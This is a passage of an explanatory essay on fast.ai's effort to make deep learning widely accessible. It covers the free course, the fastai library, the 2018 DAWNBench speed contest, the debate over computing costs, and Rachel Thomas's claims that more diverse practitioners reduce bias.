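# Rachel Thomas and fast.ai's program of democratizing deep learning

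## The founding of fast.ai and its free course

fast.ai is a small, self-funded organization that teaches deep learning, does research on it and publishes free software for it. Rachel Thomas and Jeremy Howard founded it in October 2016. They described their goal as democratizing deep learning, by which they meant enabling people of any background to build deep learning models themselves. Their best-known product is a free online course, "Practical Deep Learning for Coders". fast.ai also maintains a software library called fastai, without the dot, and has offered scholarships to people from groups that are scarce in the field.

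After a doctorate in mathematics at Duke University, Thomas worked as a quantitative analyst in energy trading, according to TEDxSanFrancisco, and then as a data scientist and engineer at Uber. She left Uber to teach programming to women at Hackbright Academy, where she stayed for a year and a half. Howard studied philosophy, spent years in management consulting and startups, and was president of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In Scale Events' *fast.ai* (2021), a conversation between the two founders, Thomas traced her interest in deep learning to a news report from around 2013 about a team that had used it to win a drug-discovery competition. She tried to learn the technique and found mostly theoretical mathematics, with very little of the code she would need to apply it. Because she had struggled even with a mathematics doctorate and a data science job, she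 wondered how hard it was for most people to get into the field.

### Deep learning and transfer learning

In machine learning, a person supplies examples rather than writing the rules as they would in ordinary programming, and the computer adjusts a model until it handles the examples well. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer uses adjustable values called weights to do simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives, then passes the results to the next layer. To train the network, the computer runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this with more examples, often many thousands of times. In an interview published as *Rachel Thomas*, Thomas said such networks do especially well at recognizing objects in pictures, translating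 text and understanding speech.

Training a neural network from scratch usually takes a lot of data and computing. Transfer learning avoids much of this by starting with a network that somebody else has already trained on a large dataset and adapting it to a new task. A network trained to sort a million photographs already detects edges, textures and shapes, so it may need only a few new pictures to learn to tell one crop disease from another. MIT Technology Review's *The startup diversifying the AI workforce beyond just "techies"* covers a talk in which Thomas described a student's network that needed only 30 data points. But in the *Rachel Thomas* interview, she said that networks still needed a lot of research to make them easier to train and less fragile.

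### The argument for domain experts

Howard set out the founding argument in *Launching fast.ai* (2016), writing on behalf of both founders. He had recently resigned as chief executive of Enlitic, which he had started to bring deep learning to medical diagnosis. His two years there had convinced him that the technology was powerful but still far from being able to help most people. Building a model was "a highly manual process". Training was slow, and even the best practitioners could not tell until the end whether it would work.

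Howard's answer was to let domain experts, people with working knowledge of a field such as medicine or farming, use the technology themselves. He argued that only they fully understand which problems in their field matter most, have access to the data needed to solve them, and know what would help or hinder a solution in practice. His main example was medical imaging. Howard counted 14 pediatric radiologists in Africa, half of them in South Africa. A programmer in California might well build software to read X-rays, but would probably not know which diagnoses a rural clinic misses most often, or have the clinic's images to train the software on.

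Howard based this on experience, including eight years as a consultant working with hundreds of domain experts, and did not compare projects run by domain experts with those run by deep learning specialists. His claim depends heavily on the word "only", but a hospital can also hire a deep learning specialist to work with a radiologist, and Howard gave no reason to think such pairs do worse. Knowing a dataset also doesn't mean controlling it, since a hospital may refuse to let its own doctors train models on patient records.

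A weaker version of the argument, that there were too few specialists in 2016, holds up better. Howard wrote in *A unique path to deep learning expertise* (2016) that acquiring a company in the Bay Area cost $5 million to $10 million for each deep learning expert on its staff. The founders also thought that these experts worked on a narrow range of problems. In the Scale Events conversation, Thomas recalled that the experts had all studied with a handful of advisors at a few schools, and Howard recalled that they were building social networks, advertising and photo sharing. He wondered who was working on disaster resilience or access to water.

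The launch plan had four steps:

1. Fix the shortage of data scientists who know deep learning.
2. Create highly automated tools for training models.
3. Build software that gives insight into the training of a model and into its results.
4. Develop "role model" applications in areas that were making poor use of deep learning.

The course was the first step, and Thomas later called it a test bed too, because teaching showed the founders where people got stuck. Howard said that after the first run they concluded that almost nothing except recognizing objects in images was practical outside academia. This led them to research how to apply transfer learning to text, and then to write software.

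### What a learner meets

The first class met on Monday evenings at the University of San Francisco in the autumn of 2016. Recordings and extra materials went online on December 24 as a massive open online course (MOOC), which Howard announced in *The Deep Learning MOOC is now available!* (2016). The online course was free and had no advertising. It required about a year of coding experience and high school mathematics.

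Howard promised that within the first half-hour, students would see seven lines of code that came close to the best available results in computer vision. Howard and Thomas's *Lesson 1 Overview* opens the online version with a model that tells cats from dogs with 97% accuracy. Learners work in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines explanation with code they can run and change. The code loads a pre-trained network and adapts it to the new pictures. Nothing in it is specific to cats and dogs, so learners can run the same lines on folders of other photographs.

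Students in the 2018 edition used deep learning on their own problems in the first week and began to learn why it works in the second, according to fast.ai's *About this course*. On the same page, fast.ai told them to set aside about ten hours a week for seven weeks. The founders often used a spreadsheet to explain difficult ideas. They laid out stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights, cell by cell, so that students could see and change every intermediate number.

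Hardware was a more stubborn obstacle. Training a network in a reasonable time takes a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. In Howard's *Making neural nets uncool again*, a guest post for Amazon, he put the cost of building a suitable computer at $1,000 or more. The course therefore taught students to rent a GPU over the internet. That cost $0.90 an hour, which was still too much for many students in poorer countries, some of whom could not get the credit card that Amazon required either. Amazon eventually gave fast.ai's students about $250,000 in credits. By the 2019 edition the hourly price had fallen below 50 cents, and the 2022 edition relied on free services. (Howard also claimed that good deep learning does not take vast computing resources at all, which fast.ai tried to demonstrate in a 2018 speed contest.)

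The founders made sure that everything ran on Windows, which Howard believed no deep learning course had done before. He pointed out that most of the world's programmers used Windows, even if it didn't seem that way in the Bay Area, and that Windows machines were cheaper and more common in developing countries. The course also had online forums where learners could ask questions and find each other, since many were the only people at their company interested in deep learning.

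This is also the meaning of fast.ai's slogan, "making neural nets uncool again". The founders explain in fast.ai's *About* that being cool is about being exclusive. They wanted to welcome people with "uncool" programming languages and operating systems, small datasets on obscure subjects, and degrees from somewhere other than Stanford.

### Teaching from the top down

Thomas explained the teaching method in October 2016, drawing on two writers on education. Paul Lockhart, a mathematician who left a university post to teach in a school, imagines a world where children may not play or hear music until they have spent a decade on notation and theory. Thomas thought mathematics really is taught this way. Several of the few existing introductions to deep learning had the same fault, opening with theorems from calculus and never reaching working code. David Perkins, an education professor at Harvard,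 calls the habit of teaching every component before showing the whole "elementitis". He contrasts this with baseball, where children have a sense of the whole game before they start batting practice, so they have a reason to practice.

Thomas illustrated the alternative with a talk by Howard on recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as text. Howard begins with a three-line version that uses a library for nearly everything. He then rebuilds the network without the library, using a lower-level framework, and finally writes all of it in basic Python. At each stage the students have something that works, and they already know what the next layer of detail is for.

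Howard recalled in the Scale Events conversation that critics said the course gave people "ideas above their station", and Thomas remembered accusations that it dumbed the subject down. The founders replied that every lesson went a level deeper than the last, and that theirs was among the few courses to teach how a computer carries out backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error.

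This quarrel is partly about what counts as learning the subject. In *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, Skycak observes of machine learning courses in general that some people set the bar as low as finishing a routine project with an off-the-shelf library, while others set it far higher. He recommends planning the route from the top down but taking each step from the bottom up. A fast.ai student meets the low standard in the first lesson but meets a higher one only by reaching the later lessons, which contain most of the theory. A student who drops out of fast.ai's course may have a working model but little idea of why it works or when it will fail, while one who drops out of a conventional course may know some calculus but have no working model.

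The method can be uncomfortable even for students who like it. Sanyam Bhutani, who was taking the course when he interviewed Thomas, told her he had found it hard to follow at first and had spent too long reading theory that Howard taught later. Thomas admitted that she still slips into the bottom-up habit herself, and she advised accepting the discomfort and carrying on.

The evidence for the top-down method is limited. Howard wrote in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2019* that research had shown the approach to "help students a lot", and cited Perkins. But that research comes from other subjects, and Thomas said she had never heard of anyone using the approach for deep learning before fast.ai. When the founders asked their first in-person class for feedback, nearly everyone found the pace about right, and almost all rated the homework as very or extremely helpful. This is encouraging,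 but it measures satisfaction among people who had applied for a place and could get help in the room, not whether they learned more than they would have from a conventional course.

### Editions and student numbers

fast.ai rebuilt the course repeatedly. The edition of January 2018 moved to PyTorch, a deep learning framework, and to the new fastai library, with about 80% new material. Howard replaced everything again for 2019. In that version students trained a classifier for pet breeds in the first lesson and built a modern image network from scratch in the last. The 2020 edition accompanied a book, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, which Howard wrote with Sylvain Gugger and which is also free to read online. By September of that year fast.ai was offering a separate free course on applied data ethics too, as AIhub's *fast.ai release new courses and more* (2020) reported.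 In Howard's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022*, he announced another complete rewrite, with nine lessons of about 90 minutes each. It was still the current edition on the course website, *Practical Deep Learning*, in July 2026.

The audience was large by any measure. In July 2017 fast.ai put the viewers of the first part in the tens of thousands. Early in 2018 Howard's post for Amazon gave a figure of over 100,000 students, and a conference biography, SciPy 2019's *Rachel Thomas*, had over 200,000. By 2022 Howard was writing of "hundreds of thousands" of students and more than six million video views. (In 2021 he remembered the very first course as having hundreds of thousands of students, which is hard to square with the 2017 figure unless he was including people who watched it later.)

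These figures come from the founders or from biographies of them, with no definition of a student. Online learners watch the videos on YouTube and receive no certificate, so it is unclear what counts as enrolling or finishing. Video views are a poor substitute, especially because Howard says people often go through the whole course about three times. After The Economist reported more than 100,000 students in 2018, a member of the course forum asked how many registered users the forum had. A reply in the thread *fast.ai in The Economist!* put the number at about 18,000. This suggests that fewer than one student in five had registered there, but it is not a completion rate, because people can take the course without joining the forum.

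### Who finishes, and who benefits

In *Lesson "0"*, a talk on how to study the course, Howard said that YouTube's viewing data showed that "a lot of people don't finish", though he gave no rate. One viewer's notes, *FastAI Lesson Zero* (2021), record his message as "Finish. The. Course." He urged viewers to tell friends or a spouse that they meant to finish, to put themselves under some social pressure.

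Stopping early is not always a failure. Howard told viewers that it was fine to decide from the beginning not to finish, and he has suggested that three lessons are enough for many people to make a reasonable start. But there is no way to tell these people apart from those who gave up.

The evidence on students' later careers has a similar gap. Howard's 2022 announcement mentions alumni who went on to Google Brain, OpenAI and Tesla, and one, Isaac Dimitrovsky, who won an international competition on scoring joint damage from X-rays. These examples show that the course can help someone achieve a great deal, but fast.ai selected them, and Dimitrovsky had already spent a couple of years experimenting with machine learning. Readers cannot tell how much fast.ai contributed to these successes without knowing how many others tried or how such people would have fared with a different course.

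No known study follows a group of fast.ai's students and measures their outcomes. fast.ai has collected some information itself, and Howard (2022) posted survey results in *FAQ, resources, and official course updates* on the forum for that year's course. A survey of forum members would tend to miss people who had stopped taking part.

Learners needed a year of coding experience and about ten free hours a week to take the course. That is a far lower bar than a doctorate, but it excludes most of the domain experts in Howard's founding argument, since few radiologists or farmers write software. In *Lesson "0"* he encouraged weak coders to learn as they went, while warning that they would find the course the most challenging. In the founders' 2021 conversation, Howard said deep learning was still "very exclusive" because people needed to know how to code, and Thomas added that the field remained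 too homogeneous. Howard's long-term solution was software so easy to use that nobody would need a course, which they agreed was many years away.

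## The fastai library and the 2018 speed contest

The fastai library was a first step toward the easy-to-use software that Howard hoped for. It is written in Python and runs on PyTorch, which handles the underlying arithmetic. In *fastai*, Howard and Gugger (2020) explained that they wanted code to be both quick to write and easy to change, and thought existing libraries made people choose between the two.

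### From a folder of photographs to a working model

Howard and Gugger's first example sorts photographs of cats and dogs by breed. It takes five instructions:

1. `from fastai.vision.all import *` loads the parts of the library that deal with images.
2. `path = untar_data(URLs.PETS)` downloads the photographs, unpacks them and records where they are on the computer.
3. `dls = ImageDataLoaders.from_name_re(...)` divides the pictures into a training set and a validation set. Each file's name includes the breed, so the user supplies a pattern for extracting it, which gives every picture its label. This instruction also brings the pictures to a common size and varies them slightly at random, for instance by cropping them differently each time.
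4. `learn = cnn_learner(dls, resnet34, metrics=error_rate)` fetches a 34-layer network that somebody has already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. It removes the final part, which sorts pictures into ImageNet's categories, and attaches a new one for the pet breeds.
5. `learn.fit_one_cycle(4)` trains the network, going through the training pictures four times.

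Howard and Gugger reported that a couple of minutes of training on one GPU gave accuracy close to the best available. The training would have cost about two cents at the 2019 rental price of 50 cents an hour.

Much of the expertise in fastai is in steps the library handles for the user, such as setting aside a validation set, the group of examples kept out of training. A network can memorize the pictures it trains on, so its score on those pictures is a poor measure of how it will do on new ones. Beginners can easily forget to hold any examples back. In fastai the third instruction does this for them, and the library prints the error rate on the held-out pictures during training.

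Other defaults came from trial and error. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which use running averages to rescale the numbers passing through. People who adapt a pretrained network often freeze its early layers, keeping those weights fixed for a while, and it is not obvious whether they should freeze the batch normalization layers too. Howard and Gugger tried many arrangements and found that the choice could often change the error rate by as much as 300%. Never freezing those layers was the only approach that worked consistently well on all their datasets, so fastai leaves them unfrozen even when the user freezes everything around them.

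The setting that users most often have to adjust themselves is the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves at every step of training:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the error grows. fastai includes a tool that runs a short mock training, raising the rate exponentially over 100 steps, and plots the error. Howard and Gugger's rule of thumb is to take the rate at which the error is lowest and divide it by ten.

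Defaults can only encode knowledge that applies to many projects. Suppose a hospital has several X-rays of each patient. A random split would put some patients in both the training set and the validation set, and the network might score well by recognizing the patient rather than the disease. fastai allows other ways of splitting the data, but somebody has to realize the project needs one. A radiologist is well placed to notice the problem if she knows what a validation set is for.

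Users who outgrow the five instructions can work at a lower level. The library has three layers, an arrangement that suits the course's top-down teaching, and the top layer is built entirely from parts of the two below. In the middle layer, users can insert their own code at any point in the training loop to read or change anything there, or to skip a step. In an early version, Howard and Gugger had to rewrite the loop itself for many new techniques, which became unwieldy. The bottom layer holds basic components. Adding AdamW, a new method of updating weights, took one changed line in fastai, while PyTorch's developers wrote a new class of more than 50 lines.

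Howard and Gugger did not test whether beginners work faster or make fewer mistakes with fastai than with other libraries. They relied on their own experience, such as reproducing recent research papers in a couple of hours, and on what users told them. The outside evidence is about speed and cost and comes from a contest at Stanford University.

### DAWNBench

DAWNBench measured the time and cost of training a model to a fixed accuracy. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, explained that this allowed different hardware, software and training methods to be compared. A system that processes images very quickly can still take longer to train a model if it has to go through them many more times.

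The contest used two sets of images. CIFAR-10 has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, and entrants had to reach 94% accuracy. ImageNet has much larger pictures in 1,000 categories, and the target was 93%, with an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses.

Howard, Gugger, Andrew Shaw and Brett Koonce entered with help from a study group of fast.ai students. They decided to take part only ten days before the contest closed on April 20, 2018. These were the main training results:

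| Task | Entry | Hardware | Time | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fast.ai, fastest | 8 GPUs | 2 min 54 s | $1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | fast.ai, cheapest | 1 GPU | 6 min 45 s | $0.26 |
| ImageNet | Google, fastest | half a TPU Pod | 30 min 43 s | not given |
| ImageNet | fast.ai | 8 GPUs | 2 h 57 min | $72.40 |
| ImageNet | Intel | 128 machines without GPUs | 3 h 26 min | not given |
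| ImageNet | Google, cheapest | 1 Cloud TPU | 7 h 29 min | $49.30 |

fast.ai won both CIFAR-10 training categories, according to the results that Stanford DAWN, the research project behind the contest, published. On ImageNet it was the fastest entry on a single machine, but three Google entries were faster. Google ran these on TPUs, chips of its own design, joined in a cluster called a TPU Pod that outsiders could not rent.

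Stanford DAWN's ImageNet list also has an entry from January 2018 by DIUX, a technology unit of the US Department of Defense. DIUX trained the same kind of network as fast.ai on the same type of Amazon machine in 14 hours 38 minutes. Three months later, fast.ai needed about a fifth of that time. Since the hardware was the same, the gain came from software and training methods.

### Bigger steps and smaller pictures

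On CIFAR-10, the main new method was super-convergence. People usually trained a network at a constant learning rate until it stopped improving, then cut the rate to a tenth and continued. In *Super-Convergence* (2017), Smith and Topin proposed a schedule called 1cycle, in which the rate starts low, climbs to an unusually high peak and then falls far below its starting value. In one of their ImageNet runs, it rose from 0.05 to 1 and then fell to 0.00005.

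Smith and Topin compared training to a walk down into a valley. The ground is steep at first, and small steps keep the walker heading in the right direction. Large steps then save a lot of time on a long, nearly flat stretch. At the end, the walker needs small steps again to settle into a narrow trough. Large steps also make it harder for a network to memorize its examples, so practitioners have to weaken other safeguards against memorizing to keep the network from learning too little. On CIFAR-10, Smith and Topin reached 92.4% accuracy in 10,000 steps, while the usual schedule peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000.

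Howard (2018) recounted in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that no academic venue had accepted the paper on super-convergence and no major library included the method. He discussed it in class, and Gugger, then a student, had a working version within 24 hours. Before fast.ai entered the contest, the leading time on CIFAR-10 was a little over an hour. The team soon cut this to about 15 minutes with super-convergence, then to under three minutes with smaller networks and more GPUs.

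Super-convergence did not work as well on ImageNet. Smith and Topin had fallen short of other researchers' accuracy there, and Howard's team could not reach 93% with very high learning rates either. They turned to progressive resizing, which the course already taught. Training starts on small pictures and moves to larger ones, because a network can learn the general look of a dog from a small picture and needs detail only later, to tell breeds apart. The team began at 128 pixels square, with about a third as many pixels as the usual 224, and finished at 288. Howard thought the variety of sizes also helped the network classify new pictures.

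### What the training cost

Howard gave the cost of the ImageNet run as $25, while the official figure was $72.40. The two figures differ only in the hourly price. The run took 2.96 hours, so the official figure works out to $24.48 an hour, Amazon's list price for that machine. The team actually used spot machines, spare capacity that Amazon sells at a discount, for about a third of the list price. At $8.16 an hour, the run cost about $24.

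On this basis, Howard claimed the lowest actual cost on ImageNet. Google's cheapest entry cost $49.30 at list price, and Google won on list prices. Howard had a reasonable case that spot prices were stable and that people who train models should use them, but he was comparing fast.ai's discounted price with Google's full price.

In August 2018 a new team cut the time to 18 minutes. In *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, Howard (2018) credited himself, Shaw (by then a former student), and Yaroslav Bulatov (a researcher at the same Defense Department unit). They used 16 of the Amazon machines, with 128 GPUs in all, for about $40. This fits the earlier rate of $8.16 an hour, at which 16 machines cost $39 for 0.3 hours. At list price the run would have cost about $118. It took 4.8 machine-hours, compared with 2.96 in April, so part of the extra speed came from more computing.

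Some of the speed came from better methods. Practitioners normally cropped each photograph to a square before the network classified it. Shaw worked out how to use the whole rectangular image, which let the network reach the target accuracy in 23% less time.

The new time was about 40% shorter than Google's April record of about 31 minutes, set with the same number of processors. Howard told MIT Technology Review, in *A small team of student AI coders beats Google's machine-learning code* (2018), that the comparison was tricky because the hardware was different. Google's time also included saving copies of the model during training. Petrik reported that Google's time was 24 minutes without those saves, which makes the new time about 25% shorter.

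### Do big results need big computers?

Howard drew a broad conclusion from this, writing in April that in 25 years of machine learning, real advances had consistently come from doing things differently rather than on a larger scale. He worried that easy access to computing was stifling his friends at Google and OpenAI, and that people without it were giving up on research they could have done. By August he was rejecting the idea that big results need big computing, saying it had "never been true" and that there was no reason that would change.

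He was answering Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and had remarked that "advantages accrue to people with big computers" after a result from the Chinese company Tencent. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (Jia, Song et al., 2018) reported training the same kind of network on ImageNet in 6.6 minutes, using 2,048 GPUs.

Clark (2018), in *Import AI 106*, compared computers to telescopes: "the bigger the computer, the farther you may be able to see". He argued that deep learning advances by experiment, with researchers trying something, looking at the result and adjusting, and that a bigger computer lets them repeat this more often. He feared that research would split into "low compute" and "high compute" camps and that universities would fall further behind companies.

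Howard replied with a list of important ideas that had not needed large computers, including batch normalization and dropout, which reduces memorizing by switching off parts of the network at random. He added that anyone could now rent a lot of computing power and pay only for what they used. In April he had also written that a good experimenter with a slow computer should always overtake a poor one with a fast computer. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Clark's point, which is about what happens when both experimenters are good.

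The two ImageNet records partly support each side. Fast.ai's run used about 38 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of Tencent's 225 or so, though on newer GPUs. But Tencent finished in little more than a third of the time, and Howard did not know whether his team could match that. Small groups can do well partly because large ones publish what they find. The August team used a trick from Tencent's paper that saved a couple of passes through the data, along with a variant of a method from Google Brain.

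Matei Zaharia, a Stanford professor who helped create DAWNBench, called fast.ai's work impressive but told MIT Technology Review that large amounts of data and computing were still key for many AI tasks. DAWNBench was a good test of efficiency, because it fixed the accuracy in advance and rewarded whoever reached it most cheaply, but it could not settle whether he was right. An entrant with a thousand times more computing could not win by building a better model, which is what the companies with the most computing have since tried to do.

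### Adapting a model and training a leading one

fast.ai's own research on language shows how far these two jobs can come apart. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, gave an early demonstration that people could adapt a pretrained language model to new tasks much as they already did with image networks. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

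1. Train a network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles totaling 103 million words.
2. Continue the same training on text from the new task, such as film reviews.
3. Add new layers and train the network to classify the text, for instance as positive or negative.

During the last two stages, the network can lose what it learned in the first. To limit this, Howard and Ruder gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times lower than that of the layer above it, so that the layers with the most general knowledge changed least. In the third stage, they also trained only the last layer at first, then included the others one at a time.

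ULMFiT beat the best earlier methods on six collections of text, cutting the error by 18% to 24% on most of them. With 100 labeled film reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also learned from 50,000 unlabeled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labeled ones. The Wikipedia stage took the most computation but had to be done only once. Howard and Ruder published the resulting model, so others could start from the second stage.

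Companies still train language models on general text first and adapt them afterwards, but the first stage has become very expensive for anyone who wants to lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the group's data to chart the record cost of a training run over time. That record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

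Even that leaves out most of the cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, data generation, basic research and other work. This strongly supports Clark's telescope comparison, because the leading companies use most of their research computing to find out what works.

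Spending has kept climbing. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's total bill for computing and infrastructure, including running models for customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Clark's worry about universities has held up too. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

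Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt, give Howard's side of the argument more support. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index combining many tests. The gap is wider for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the smaller figures may understate the gap.

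A lag of less than a year is short for someone who wants a useful tool. A practitioner can take a model close to the best available and adapt it to her own problem without paying for the general training. Howard wanted this for domain experts, and it is now possible for far more than sorting photographs.

But somebody still has to pay for that training. Denain and Wu reported that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish many of their models, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over about a year. OpenAI spent far more, and Denain and Wu suggested that companies behind the leaders can save money by learning from them, but found the evidence inconclusive. A study group with some Amazon credits still could not afford anything close to these sums, so people who adapt open-weight models depend on companies like these continuing to give them away.

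## Whether more diverse practitioners reduce harm

Free courses and free models let more people build with deep learning, but they don't settle who those people will be. Thomas thought this mattered to everyone whom the technology affects. Thomas (2017), in *Diversity Crisis in AI, 2017 edition*, wrote that the people using deep learning were overwhelmingly white and male. She made two claims about what a more varied group would change:

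- It would notice and prevent biases that a uniform group builds into its software.
- It would work on problems that a uniform group doesn't know exist.

Thomas usually claimed both that more diverse practitioners would make less biased products and that they would work on neglected problems, but these claims need different evidence. A farmer may solve a problem that no engineer has thought of and still train his model on unrepresentative data. In the *Rachel Thomas* interview, she distinguished bias in products from the question of "what products actually get created". She reasoned that most people make products for problems they have experienced, so a narrow group of makers will neglect other people's problems.

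Thomas also argued for wider participation in a TEDx talk, *Artificial Intelligence needs all of us*, which explained why AI should be accessible even to people without a background in mathematics. She considers herself an unlikely AI researcher. TEDxSanFrancisco describes how she went from a poor city in Texas to a mathematics doctorate, and later almost quit the tech industry. When people asked her whether it was risky to give everyone access to AI, she answered that it was riskier for an exclusive and homogeneous group to develop it alone.

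### The evidence for the claim about bias

Thomas's most technical example was Word2Vec, a Google tool that turns each word into a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, and arithmetic on the numbers can capture meaning. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker". This worried Thomas because developers were building Word2Vec into many other programs.

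Thomas also gave examples of bias that were easier to see. Google Photos labeled Black people as "gorillas" in 2015. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", but Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Swarthmore College's *Deep Thinker*, a profile of Thomas, adds FaceApp, a photo app whose "Hot" filter lightened people's skin. Thomas expected deep learning to spread bias further than simpler methods because it worked so well that people would use it for far more decisions, including in medicine, hiring and criminal justice. She did not think it was more biased than those methods.

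Alongside these failures, she cited figures on who was building the technology. Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had 44 men and 3 women. A year earlier, fast.ai had reported 3 women in a group of 35, so the group had grown by 12 people with no net gain in women. Thomas rejected the excuse that there was nobody to hire, pointing to more than 1,000 women active in machine learning. She also expected little change from Google's program to retrain its own engineers in AI, because only 3% of its technical employees were Black or Latino.

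This evidence shows that uniform groups were building AI and that some AI products were biased. It doesn't show that the uniformity caused the bias, because Thomas had no diverse team to compare them with. Her staff figures were also for Google Brain, not for the people who released Google Photos.

The claim is more plausible for some of Thomas's examples than for others. An employee with dark skin might well have found the Google Photos error by trying the app on family pictures. The Word2Vec analogies came from the training text, so any team that trained the tool on the same text would have got much the same results, though somebody still had to think of checking for them. Thomas wrote that Google Translate "continues to" give sexist translations, which suggests that people had already noticed the problem and that noticing it had not been enough to fix it.

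### The scholarships

fast.ai's response was to pay for places in its classroom course. In 2016 it offered one full-tuition fellowship, open to women, people of color and LGBTQ people. For the course that began in October 2017 it offered more, and also accepted people with disabilities and veterans. Applicants had to meet the course's usual coding requirement, set aside eight hours a week and attend the evening classes in downtown San Francisco. They sent a résumé and a paragraph on a problem to which they wanted to apply deep learning. fast.ai ran a separate program for people who wanted to follow the course from other countries.

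The number of scholarships depended on donations, and fast.ai asked companies to sponsor places at $1,500 each. In *New Opportunities For New Deep Learning Practitioners*, Thomas (2018) thanked Amazon Web Services, Facebook and several smaller sponsors. Later that year, fast.ai named Facebook among the "elite and exclusive" companies whose technology had already done harm. More than 70 people applied, including senior software engineers, startup founders and a researcher who had published in *Nature*. One of the fellows, Dawit Haile, had studied computer science in Eritrea without an internet connection. He credited the course with helping him get a job as a data scientist, and was building a program in his spare time to translate between English and Tigrinya, his native language.

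Thomas said the scholarships made the class much more diverse, though she gave the number of applicants but not the number of awards. They could do less about the field as a whole, because they help people enter it but can't make employers treat them well. In the same interview in which she praised the scholarships, Thomas said that women leave the tech industry at more than twice the rate of men, in many cases because of a hostile atmosphere.

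### Goats, rainforests and Urdu

The claim about unknown problems rests mainly on what fast.ai's students built. Thomas's favorite example was Cory Spencer, who farms dairy goats on Vancouver Island. One of his goats suffered permanent damage from mastitis, an infection of the udder, before he could detect it. *Dairy farming, solar panels, and diagnosing Parkinson's disease* (Thomas, 2019) describes how Spencer combined a heat-sensing camera with deep learning to detect infected areas, which are warmer than the tissue around them. His tool found infections before there were visible symptoms, at a tenth of the cost of existing methods.

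Thomas said she would never have thought of this application. MIT Technology Review reported that she talked about such students at a conference in 2018 and told the audience, "You know about problems no one else knows about." That claim is a little too strong for mastitis, which costs the dairy industry billions of dollars a year by estimates Thomas cites. Spencer gave a better explanation when he said that cow farmers already had advanced equipment, but "the goat folk are always neglected". The problem was well known, but few people with the skills to solve it had any reason to work on goats.

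Other students started from problems they knew personally. Benson Nyabuti Mainye, a Kenyan microbiologist, had seen laboratory scientists spend up to five hours identifying the cells on one slide, and he built a classifier for immune cells. Dennis Graham, who was 73 and whose wife had lived with Parkinson's disease for 25 years, worked on diagnosing it from recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. His team had struggled for two years with traditional methods. When he switched to deep learning, it turned out that the usual data preparation had been removing information a neural network could use.

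In the work on illegal deforestation, the problem came from an outside organization rather than from the fast.ai student involved. Hooker and McPherson's *Data Science for Good* (2017) describes a project in which volunteers applied deep learning to sound streamed from rainforests in Peru, Ecuador and Brazil. Sara Hooker was a fast.ai student who had started coding only about two years before. Rainforest Connection, which was already working on the problem, got help from Delta Analytics, a nonprofit that provides free data science consulting. fast.ai contrasted its own approach with the traditional one of starting with an AI expert and giving them a problem. This project was close to the traditional approach, yet it still reached a problem far from Silicon Valley.

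These stories show that people from outside the usual circles can find useful work that others have left undone, but not how often this happens, since fast.ai chose which ones to tell. They also fit the founders' argument for domain experts better than an argument about race or gender. Spencer knew about goats because he farmed them, while the scholarships selected people by gender, race, sexuality, disability or military service. The two kinds of diversity sometimes overlap, as they did for Haile, whose background gave him both the language and a reason to care about translating it.

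Solving a neglected problem does not guarantee less bias, either. Samar Haider, a language researcher in Pakistan, collected Urdu text with more than 150 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) and used it to train numerical representations of words. Thomas (2017), in *Deep Learning*, quoted him as saying that nobody had done this for Urdu before. The work helped Urdu speakers, but it used the same kind of method as Word2Vec, which would pick up any stereotypes in Urdu text just as readily.

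### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the claim about bias directly with about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly 80% were bootcamp students at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers with an average of about four years' experience.

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's math scores from biographical details of the kind found on a job application. The engineers then ran their programs on 20,000 people who were not in the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The data came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare the predictions with people's real scores. They also fed in pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

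The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

1. Biased training data and no further help. This was the comparison group.
2. Training data without the bias.
3. The biased data, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

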